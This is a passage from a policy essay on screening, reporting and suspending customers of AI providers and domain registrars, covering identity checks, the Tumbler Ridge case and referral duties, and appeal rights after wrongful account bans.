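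Checks on individual ChatGPT users are meant to establish their age. Since January 2026 OpenAI has estimated from people's behaviour whether they are under 18, and an adult wrongly judged to be a minor can prove their age with a document or a live selfie. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) reports that OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult. This protects the person's privacy but would not help anyone trace a criminal.

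Anthropic announced in June 2026 that from 8 July it might ask some Claude users to verify their identity. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that this can involve a government document and sometimes a selfie. Anthropic may require the check when someone uses certain features, or when it has concerns about safety or the integrity of its service. It expects to use the check more widely as AI agents take on more complex tasks. Like a bank questioning an unusual payment, this approach spares most customers, but it works only if Anthropic notices something unusual.

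For a few models, customers must be approved as well as identified. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. Two weeks later the government let it offer Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On the same day OpenAI said that only government-approved customers could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol at first, and that it did not want this to become the norm.

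*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this control over access as a shift of power from AI companies to the government. The rules for joining the "trusted partner" programme, which gave early access, were hard to discover, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were uncertain about the programme. By contrast, a customer who fails a registrar's identity check knows what the registrar asked for.

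Anthropic still restricts its Mythos models. According to its announcement of November 2026, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, while anyone can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Screening customers this way seems reasonable when an ability is dangerous and only a few people need it. It would be a poor way to prevent bank fraud, because millions of honest customers need a model that can write a polite message about an account.

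### Weighing the case for screening

| Scheme | Whom it checks | Status | Would it stop the fraudster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Article 28 | People who register domain names | In force through national laws | Only if he has no working contact |
| Commerce proposal | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Pending since 2024 | Perhaps, if he is foreign and the cloud company realises it |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Customers renting enough power to train the most capable models | Proposal | No |
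| SB 1047 | Much the same customers | Vetoed in 2024 | No |
| OpenAI's check on organisations | Organisations that want advanced models through the API | In use | Only if he wants one of those models |
| Anthropic's check on Claude users | Some users, depending on what they do | In use since July 2026 | Perhaps, if his activity looks unusual |

Business groups criticized the Commerce proposal as expensive and ineffective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that identity checks especially burden small firms and do little against large-scale abuse, and it wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) stressed that most of its members are small or medium-sized.

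Both groups represent companies that would have to pay for the checks, but the concern about small firms is fair. The department could only estimate that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, 99% of which have 500 employees or fewer. A large cloud company can spread the cost of a verification system over millions of customers, which a hosting firm with ten employees cannot do.

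Demanding checks on customers seem to deter criminals, while light ones inconvenience everyone and may achieve very little. INFERMAL found fewer phishing names, even relative to legitimate ones, where registries or registrars restricted who could buy. It found no such difference for checks on email addresses and telephone numbers.

Criminals can also respond to a demanding check by stealing identities. Nosyk and colleagues expect that if every registrar were strict, some phishers would use stolen documents or hack existing websites instead of buying domain names. AI providers face the same problem. The thieves in Microsoft's Storm-2139 case used keys belonging to customers who already had legitimate accounts, so no check on new customers would have stopped them.

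When a customer signs up with a stolen identity, its real owner may come under suspicion for the fraud. Each company that keeps copies of passports also creates another collection worth stealing. A provider can reduce that danger by having a specialist verify the document and report only the result, but then the provider has less information to give the police. Laws that require checks should specify who keeps the documents, for how long, and who may see them.

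Foreign and poorer customers are likely to have the most trouble with screening. Under the Commerce proposal, a student in Nairobi would have to prove her identity to rent a machine that a student in Ohio could rent by filling in a form. OpenAI requires a physical document, which excludes people who don't have one it accepts. Its 90-day limit could delay a freelance developer who sets up accounts for several small clients. Dissidents and journalists may have good reasons not to link their names to what they ask a model.

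These costs would be easier to justify if the checks fell mainly on people who buy in bulk. Suppose each criminal buys 40 domain names, each honest customer buys two, and criminals buy 10% of all names. For every 10,000 names sold, there would be 25 criminals and 4,500 honest customers, so a registrar that checked everyone would check 180 honest people for each criminal. If it checked only new customers who wanted more than ten names, it would check all 25 criminals and almost nobody else, but criminals could learn to avoid the check by buying ten or fewer at a time.

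Ending discounts for new customers who buy in bulk would be simpler still and would require no personal data. The fraudster paid $80 for his names at $2 each. He would have paid $400 at $10 each, which might not have stopped him but would have made each suspended name a more serious loss. Price would be a much weaker deterrent for a model API provider, because a few thousand short messages cost so little to generate.

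A provider could limit how much a new account can use until the customer proves their identity or builds up a record of honest use. A student would rarely reach the limit. A fraudster could try to get around it by opening dozens of small accounts, so the provider would also have to look for linked accounts.

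## Reporting dangerous users to the authorities

Suppose the registrar has suspended the fraudster's 40 domain names, the host has shut down his server and the model API provider has closed his account, but none of them has told the police. He can then start again tomorrow under a new identity. Ending a customer's service is separate from reporting him to the authorities, and registrars' contracts deal almost entirely with ending service.

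Cutting off service without reporting the customer is tolerable for phishing, because the links stop working once the domain names are suspended. It is much worse when a customer is planning to kill someone. Closing that person's chatbot account removes a source of advice, but they are still free and possibly armed.

### What registrars owe the police

Section 3.18.3 of the RAA gives registrars 24 hours to review well-founded reports from the police and similar authorities in their own country. The reports can concern any illegal use of a domain name, so the police could report fake shops, which usually fall outside the definition of DNS abuse.

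But the duty begins only when an authority sends a report. A registrar that came across a customer's plans for a murder could suspend the domain name, tell nobody and still comply with section 3.18.3. ICANN sent no notices under the section in the year to May 2026, so it is unclear how strictly it would enforce even the duty to respond.

### Laws that require a report

Article 18 of the DSA goes further and requires a host to promptly inform the authorities of the EU country concerned when it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty applies whether the crime has already happened or is only likely. If the host can't tell which country is concerned, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol. Bank fraud doesn't normally threaten anyone's life, so the fraudster's host would have no duty to report him.

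Article 18 applies only to hosts, and a chatbot or model API may not count as one. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and describes disclosures about government orders, user notices, complaints and OpenAI's own moderation, but none about warnings under Article 18.

American law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. Companies must report this material once they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report.

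OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Reporting on that scale is feasible partly because software can compare images with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. A reviewer can also often recognise the material, as with a phishing page, without working out what the user intends. A conversation about killing someone is harder to judge because it might be a plan, a scene from a novel or an angry person venting.

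China's rules for generative AI, which make providers report users engaged in illegal activity, reach much further than either law.

### When American law permits a warning

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages to disclose their contents. As an exception, a provider may disclose messages to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act predates chatbots, and it isn't obvious how it applies to conversations with them.

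The exception permits a warning but doesn't require one. OpenAI (2026) applies nearly the same test to government requests, disclosing data only in response to valid legal process or in such an emergency. It received 10 emergency requests from the authorities in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case. In the next six months it received 28. These counts don't include the warnings that OpenAI sends on its own initiative.

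The Act's definition of a governmental entity includes only American bodies. A company that wanted to send a user's messages to the Canadian police might therefore have to rely on another exception or go through an American agency.

The emergency exception wouldn't cover the fraudster, because nobody's life is in danger. The police could still get a warrant for his messages, but they would first need to know which company to serve it on.

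### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people, five of them students, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) received information about the account only after the attack, according to Global News.

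In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to the Canadian government, Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote that OpenAI employees had debated a referral before the company's leaders decided the conversations did not meet the threshold.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. It can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and it would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

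O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, apparently before the attack. If the new criteria were already in force, OpenAI had a closed case on file that met them and could have found it by reviewing recent bans. She did not mention any such review. A company that lowers its threshold should review its recent decisions, because the people involved are still free.

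The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then reported that account to the police.

OpenAI promised Canada a direct contact for its police and better detection of returning users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a procedure in which software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a small number of cases go to a deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult cases.

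OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, but it did not break the figure down (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). That is about two a day, compared with some 700 daily reports to NCMEC. OpenAI also gave no baseline, as Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), so we can't tell how much difference the looser criteria made or how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

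### The lawsuits against OpenAI

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California on 21 September 2026. Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, after seven suits by families in April and thirty more on 2 September. The province wants to recover public spending, including on policing, health care and a new school, but has not said how much.

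The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the complaint: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." No court has tested these claims.

The main claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the patient killed her. The court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

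No court has extended this duty to an AI company, and there are good reasons to doubt that one will. Therapists have a professional relationship with their patients and the training to assess them. California also limits therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. When the province sued, the public did not know whether the attacker had threatened anyone in particular, because OpenAI had refused to give the province the conversations. OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep them secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

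Other claims depend less on the comparison with a therapist. The province argues that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse, and that it publicly undertook to detect and refer threats but did so carelessly. A claim that OpenAI aided the attack would require proof of knowledge and intent, which American courts have made hard to establish in other cases against companies whose customers did harm.

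OpenAI called the attack "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police. By 22 September it had not responded to the substance of any of the cases. It had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier ones, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. These reasons suggest OpenAI may later argue that others also had chances to prevent the attack.

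The province's attorney general replied that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), the premier blames OpenAI for the September suits and accuses it of walking away from mediation.

### A Canadian bill without a duty to report

Canada's government introduced an online safety bill on 10 June 2026, four months after the attack. Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation as soon as a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone else. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where they could reach a person.

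The bill would require the company to give a new regulator its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", along with the number of notifications, the police forces it had notified and the circumstances. It would not require the company to notify the police, so a company with no criteria and no notifications could comply by reporting that it had neither. Section 52 would let the government add measures by regulation, which could later include a duty to notify.

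The bill covers chatbots open to the public that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. It would probably not cover a company that only supplies a model through an API.

British Columbia wanted more from the online safety bill, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), and in September it also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code. After O'Leary's letter, CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argued that the gap between OpenAI's promises and their implementation makes enforceable duties necessary. The bill would at least make companies disclose what they do, which OpenAI's figure of "over 200" doesn't show.

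*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, in the Epoch Times, objects that companies would have to monitor every conversation to find the ones section 51 covers. They would, but a program could check each message and interrupt the user without any employee reading the conversation, which would intrude less than a referral to the police.

The bill has not passed. A parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left on 5 December and will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

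### Reporting customers who rent AI chips

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips from an American cloud provider. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026 to address this gap. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Department of Commerce suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

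The bill's sponsors argue that existing law, apparently the Stored Communications Act, prevents companies from giving the government customers' content or records. The Act's emergency exception would not help, because renting chips to train a model puts nobody in immediate danger of death. The bill would protect companies by creating a lawful way to report. As IANS describes the bill, a company that did not report would face no penalty.

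Other descriptions make the bill sound stricter. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that the bill's text would require cloud companies to check whether certain foreign customers were using American data centres to train AI models. Moolenaar also spoke of requiring companies to verify their users' identities. A bill could combine compulsory identity checks with voluntary reports, but these are very different burdens. As of 30 June, the bill had no number yet.

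Voluntary reporting is a smaller step than the 2024 Commerce proposal, which would have required companies to report foreign customers' AI training. Voluntary reporting also lets each company decide what looks suspicious. A company usually can't see what a customer is training, so a Chinese university studying weather might look much like a military contractor, and it could report both.

### Whether more reports would save lives

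The case for a duty to report threats of violence is that the police can do things no AI company can. They can visit someone, check whether that person owns guns and compare the report with what they already know. A conversation that seems ambiguous to a reviewer in California may look different to an officer who has been to the same address before. Most people would think several hundred reports worth making if one of them prevented a massacre.

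But attackers are so rare that even a company that was very accurate at identifying them would mostly report harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. The company identifies nine of the ten and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of everyone else. The police would receive nine correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. If the company wrongly reported only one in a million, the police would still receive about 100 false reports along with the nine correct ones.

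The harm from a false report depends on how the police respond. A phone call may only embarrass someone, but sending armed officers to the home of a person in a mental health crisis may endanger them. A small police force could also spend so much time on weak reports that it responds late to a strong one. NCMEC sorts reports of child abuse before they reach the police, but nobody does the same for threats of violence, so OpenAI has to find the right police force itself.

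People who fear a visit from the police may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, most of which never lead to violence. The chatbot then couldn't refer them to crisis services. Therapists face the same problem. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that had introduced duties to warn at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study of a different profession, but it is a good reason not to assume that more warnings always mean fewer deaths.

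Some of the surveillance that opponents object to already happens, since OpenAI's software examines conversations and its staff read some of them. A reporting duty would change who else learns what they find. If a government also required companies to search, they would be doing the state's searching without a warrant. In the United States, a court might then treat the company as an agent of the government and exclude the evidence. *Bill C-34* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada's legal review of the Canadian bill, lists protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

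Another weakness of a duty that depends on what a company knows is that the company can avoid it by not looking. The province's main claim is possible only because OpenAI's systems flagged the account and its staff reviewed it. A provider that never checked its users' conversations would have had nothing to report. A court that punished OpenAI without setting any standard for companies that don't look could leave the public less safe.

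Despite these problems, a narrow duty to report seems justified when trained reviewers have concluded that someone poses a credible and imminent risk to another person's life. The law should protect companies that report in good faith, and companies should publish how many of their referrals were justified, as far as the police will tell them. A broader duty to report anyone who mentions violence would probably do more harm than good.

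### What banks report

The domain system offers little help in designing a duty to report dangerous users. A registrar rarely sees any evidence of a customer's intentions beyond the domain name and the web page, and suspending the name usually ends the harm. ICANN could require registrars to send reports, but as a private body with no power over the police, it could not require the police to read them.

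Banks are a closer precedent. An American bank that suspects a crime involving a transaction of $5,000 or more must generally send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. It has 30 days to do so, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, and must also call the authorities immediately about urgent matters. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

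| Rule | Is reporting compulsory? | What prompts a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 18 | Yes, for hosts | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Authorities of the EU country concerned, or Europol |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Yes | Knowledge of apparent material | NCMEC |
| US emergency exception | No | Good-faith belief that someone risks death or serious injury | An American public authority |
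| Canada's Bill C-34 | No | The company's own criteria, if it has any | The RCMP or another police force |
| Cloud Security Act | No, as IANS describes it | Suspected misuse by customers linked to adversaries | Department of Commerce |
| US bank reports | Yes | Suspicion of crime above a set amount | FinCEN |

This system would work well against the fraudster. His model API provider could report the 40 links, his payment details and the times of his requests. An agency that received similar reports from his bank and his cloud company could then connect them. A delay of a few weeks would matter less than it does when suspending a phishing page, because the purpose is to find the man. The agency would not need a central register of AI customers, since it would hold records only of people whom companies had reported.

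The bank reporting system would suit threats of violence much less well. A thirty-day deadline is far too long for an imminent attack, so the urgent telephone call would have to become the normal procedure. Banks also have a strong incentive to report too much, because regulators can fine them for missing a crime but seldom penalise an unnecessary report. Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. An AI company facing the same penalties would probably refer every conversation that worried its lawyers, and a false report about violence can bring the police to someone's door.

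## Wrongful suspensions and the right to appeal

Suppose the florist adds a payment page to her website, and her registrar mistakes it for phishing and suspends her domain name. Her website and email stop working, so she may not even receive the registrar's message. Because she has only one domain name, the suspension harms her more than it would harm the fraudster, who expects to lose names and keeps spares.

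### Getting a suspended name back

The florist's first step is to complain to the registrar. According to ICANN's *Registrant Rights and Remedies* (2026), registrars must tell customers how to raise concerns and resolve disputes. But ICANN's compliance staff cannot evaluate a decision to suspend a name under the registrar's terms of service, or make the registrar reverse it. They can only check whether she had access to those terms and agreed to them.

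She could try moving the name to another registrar. ICANN does enforce its transfer rules, but they let a registrar refuse a transfer when it has evidence of fraud, and this registrar thinks it has some. If the registry suspended the name, moving it wouldn't help, because only the registry can lift its own suspension.

The florist's only remaining option is to sue for breach of contract, but the terms she accepted probably give the registrar wide discretion, and a lawsuit could take months while her shop earns nothing.

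ICANN's contracts give a registrant no right to appeal an abuse suspension. By contrast, a company that thinks someone else's domain name infringes its trademark can take the dispute to an independent panel, under a policy that binds every registrar.

### The case for an appeal

ARTICLE 19 (2026) interviewed 35 people from registries, registrars, industry associations and civil society groups. It concluded that most registries have no procedure for contesting a suspension, and that registrants often don't know about the suspension. Nearly all the registries interviewed had a clause letting them suspend names at their discretion. One interviewee said ICANN's contracts require no contact "where a registrant can say 'I think you got this wrong'". A registrar must explain how to raise a dispute, but it could publish an email address and reject every complaint sent there.

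Its case studies show how much harm a suspension can do. In 2023 the registry for Belarus's .by domain told the Belarusian Association of Journalists, which was operating in exile, to prove its identity in person, and suspended its domain name when it could not. The association had to give all its staff new email addresses. It also had to warn its contacts, because a message from an old address might now come from the government.

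But these cases are weak evidence for a new rule at ICANN. Three of the four involve country-code domains, which ICANN's contracts don't cover. In the fourth, Spanish police ordered the .cat registry to block domain names before Catalonia's 2017 independence referendum. None involves a registrar that mistook a legitimate website for phishing, and it is unclear how often that happens.

Under the proposal, ICANN would require registries and registrars to let registrants contest suspensions and to review their complaints properly. If a registrar ignored the florist's complaint, she could go to ICANN, which would check only whether the registrar had reviewed it, not whether its decision was right. Public Interest Registry already has a public appeals process for .org. Shapiro of ARTICLE 19, writing in CircleID, wants ICANN to start a separate policy process to set standard procedures.

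CircleID's *Procedural resilience or technological rigidity* (2026) objects that ARTICLE 19's preference for removing content at its source leaves authorities waiting for foreign cooperation while the number of victims grows. It points out that criminals can rotate hundreds of entry points within hours. This is a good argument against holding a hearing before a suspension, but not against allowing an appeal afterwards, because the domain name can stay suspended during the review.

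### ICANN and website content

ICANN would find it harder to hear such appeals itself, because its bylaws bar it from regulating website content outside its mission. Anyone materially affected by a breach of the bylaws can take ICANN to an independent review, and the decision is binding on ICANN. For example, a registrar could use this review to challenge an ICANN order to suspend names over defamatory articles.

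In *Notice and Takedown in the Domain Name System*, Bridy argues that ICANN has drifted into regulating content through its contracts. Since 2013, its standard contract for new top-level domains has required registrants' terms to prohibit piracy and counterfeiting as well as phishing, with suspension as a possible penalty. Two registry operators, Donuts and Radix, then agreed to treat the Motion Picture Association of America as a "trusted notifier" of pirate websites. According to Digital Watch's *Content regulation and private ordering at internet governance institutions*, Bridy explained that the Donuts agreement let the registry suspend domains when registrars were reluctant to, without public due process. ICANN did not judge any of the websites, but Bridy blames it for making the arrangement possible without securing any procedural protection for registrants.

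Bridy also feared what would happen if such programmes grew. Her reply to the internet engineer Paul Vixie, *A Response to Paul Vixie's "Notice, Takedown, Borders, and Scale"* (2017), cites a Google filing on a programme in which trusted partners reported links for removal from search results. Google stated that 99.95% of the reported links had never been in its search index. The comparison with domain names is loose, since Donuts refused automated reports and had acted on few names. Vixie expected public scrutiny to restrain the notifiers, but Bridy pointed out that neither Donuts nor the film association had any binding duty to report what they did.

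The closed list of DNS abuse partly addresses this worry. ICANN can punish a registrar under section 3.18.2 for ignoring phishing but not for ignoring piracy, and it can't extend the list on its own. But Bridy was mainly concerned with what registries do voluntarily under contracts that ICANN wrote. The list sets only the minimum that registrars must act on, so a registrar can still suspend the florist's domain name for anything its own terms prohibit.

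### The human rights assessment

The GNSO's August 2026 report on searches for associated names summarises an assessment of how these searches could affect human rights, mainly privacy, due process, freedom of expression and freedom of association. According to the assessment, harm is likely to be limited because a search requires actionable evidence, must comply with the law and the registrar's contracts, and should be proportionate.

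The requirement for evidence offers limited protection because the evidence concerns the domain name that prompted the search, while the person most at risk of a mistake owns a different name that the registrar has linked to it. That owner depends on the registrar's judgement about what is proportionate and on local law. Some members of the working group objected that the law alone is not enough, because some countries have weak privacy protections.

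The group was asked in its charter whether registrants harmed by a search would have a remedy, but its recommendations offer none. The group also assessed its own proposal, so the assessment was not independent. It could still fix part of the problem with little extra work, because registrars would already have to keep records of each search to show ICANN. They could be required to give an affected registrant the part that explains why they suspended the name.

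### Reasons, complaints and outside review in the EU

The DSA gives users of online services more protection. Under Article 17, a host that removes content or suspends an account for breaking the law or its terms must give the customer specific reasons, including the facts and rule it relied on, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision.

Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and forbids platforms to resolve those complaints by software alone. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but a platform that loses must pay the body's fees.

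Only Article 17 would help the florist. It requires a company that just rents out server space to give her reasons for a suspension, whereas Articles 20 and 21 apply only to platforms and exempt most small ones. Her registrar doesn't even have to give her reasons, because the DSA's introductory text lists registrars among services that merely transmit information.

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People tend to appeal when they think they have a good case, so these are not error rates for all decisions, but they are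 good evidence that platforms make many mistakes they can correct on appeal.

AI users may have trouble finding an appeals body that will hear their disputes. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about suspended accounts but covers only six social media platforms and no AI service.

### Eleven million closed accounts

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it receives. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with later editions of the same page, titled *System Trust and Reporting* (2025 to 2026).

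| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on appeal, or about 3% of those appealed. In the next six months it overturned 42,000, or nearly 11%. Between the two periods, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them, but we can't tell which from the totals.

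The totals also don't show how many bans were wrong. Successful appeals amounted to only 0.4% of the bans in early 2026, but the holders of about 11 million banned accounts didn't appeal. Many of those accounts probably belonged to people who had opened them in bulk and knew why they had lost them. If 1% belonged to innocent customers, that would be about 110,000 wrongful bans, well over twice the number that Anthropic reversed. The totals also don't separate fraud from use in an unsupported country, or a student's account from a company's.

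OpenAI's EU report for 2025 includes data on complaints under Article 20 and disputes under Article 21 of the DSA. It covers services including ChatGPT and the Sora video generator, but not the API. OpenAI also records warnings as suspensions of service, so the suspension figures are higher than the number of lost accounts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is also narrow, covering only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA. A business that loses access to a model API may have no right to complain under the DSA.

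### When a whole company loses access

Both companies let banned users appeal through a form. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to log in with the banned account to reach the form. People whose personal accounts were banned under the usage policy can still export their data, which helps anyone with months of work stored there.

OpenAI's procedure has a serious weakness. On 5 June 2026, it restored the accounts of users it had wrongly suspended, less than three hours after it began investigating, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user called Madbaron (2026) complained that they had appealed immediately and lost, while people who had waited got their accounts back. A reply on OpenAI's forum stated that Madbaron's account was banned a day before the mass suspension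 and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually.

The exchange does not show whether the ban was justified. The reply did confirm that support staff cannot start a second review after a final decision. That rule stops fraudsters from appealing endlessly, but it should not apply when a provider later discovers a fault in its own detection system.

In November, OpenAI users again reported sudden account closures, including of $200-a-month subscriptions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified. OpenAI directed people to its appeal form without explaining the closures, according to the Chinese business outlet 每经网, and had not said how many accounts it had closed.

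A business can lose every employee's access at once. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, which cut staff off from data and routine work. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO, and issues warning* quotes the notice, which stated that Anthropic's team had reviewed the automated system's findings, but the firm still did not know which rule it was accused of breaking.

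Belo's only way to appeal was a Google Form. The company regained access after about 15 hours, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, and its technology chief said the suspension was apparently a false positive. He had complained publicly on Twitter and partly credited it for the restored access. An appeal system is poor if it works faster for people with an audience, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that many other users claimed to have been filling in the same form for months.

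The damage is greater when a company has built its product on a model API, because its customers lose service too. The company can keep a second provider ready, and it can usually change models more easily than the florist can change her domain name. But a small firm may not have the time or money to maintain two versions of its software.

### Why providers may suspend too readily

Suppose a law fines a provider for serving an abuser but not for suspending an honest customer. Let p be the probability that a customer is an abuser, L the profit the provider loses by suspending an honest customer, and F the fine. Suspending the customer costs the provider (1 − p)L on average, and doing nothing costs it pF. It saves money by suspending whenever

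p > L / (L + F)

If L is $100 and F is $9,900, the threshold is 1%, so the provider would do best to close accounts that are almost 99% likely to be honest. The formula leaves out the customer's own losses, so a ban costs the provider no more when it ruins a small business than when it annoys a hobbyist.

Making the provider pay for wrongful suspensions would help. If each one cost it another $900 in compensation and fees, the threshold for suspending would rise to about 9%. The standard of evidence matters more, because ICANN can penalise a registrar only if it had actionable evidence. A 5% suspicion falls far short of that, so the registrar risks no penalty by leaving the name active while it investigates. It might still suspend too many names if it couldn't predict how ICANN would judge the evidence.

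Registrars have had a one-sided duty to act on abuse since 2024, but there is little sign that they suspend names too readily. Many reported names stay active for more than a week, and Trustname is the only registrar that ICANN has terminated for ignoring abuse. The risk of excessive suspensions would grow if penalties became more common. AI providers already close huge numbers of accounts even though they have no comparable duty, perhaps because they lose almost no money when they drop a customer who pays little or nothing.

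### Safeguards and who would enforce them

A suspended customer needs to know which rule they supposedly broke and roughly what they did. A provider can name the rule and the date without revealing how it detected the violation, which should ease providers' worry that explanations teach criminals to avoid detection. Someone who did not make the original decision should review any appeal. One working day would be a reasonable limit for a business whose product has stopped working. The account can stay closed during the review, so a fraudster can't regain access just by appealing.

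A provider that finds a fault in its detection system should reopen every decision the fault affected, including those it called final. Any AI company or registrar could adopt these measures now without a central body.

Measuring wrongful bans requires an outside auditor, who could examine a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose owners never appealed. If 30 out of 1,000 were mistakes, the error rate would be about 3%, a figure that can't be calculated from Anthropic's appeal totals. A government would probably have to require providers to give the auditor access to their records, but nobody would need a register of all AI customers.

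Under Article 21, regulators in different EU countries can certify separate appeal bodies, so outside appeals don't need a single central one either. Governments could extend that system to AI accounts and keep the rule that the company pays the fees when it loses. ICANN could require registrars to review complaints by adding that duty to the contracts it already enforces.

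## Where refused customers go, and who could control access to AI

A fraudster has no reason to appeal when a company closes his account. He knows why the company closed it, and he can open another one elsewhere in a few minutes. A suspension therefore achieves little if the next company will serve him.

ICANN can revoke the accreditation of a registrar that takes in customers everyone else has refused. Hosts also have duties to act on abuse, but no organization accredits them, so hosting shows what happens when nobody can remove a company that ignores its duties.

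### Hosts that survived sanctions

A bulletproof host knowingly rents servers to criminals. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in the United States and five other countries, describes hosts that don't cooperate in good faith with court orders or victims' complaints. Some demand so much paperwork that even the police struggle to get anything removed.

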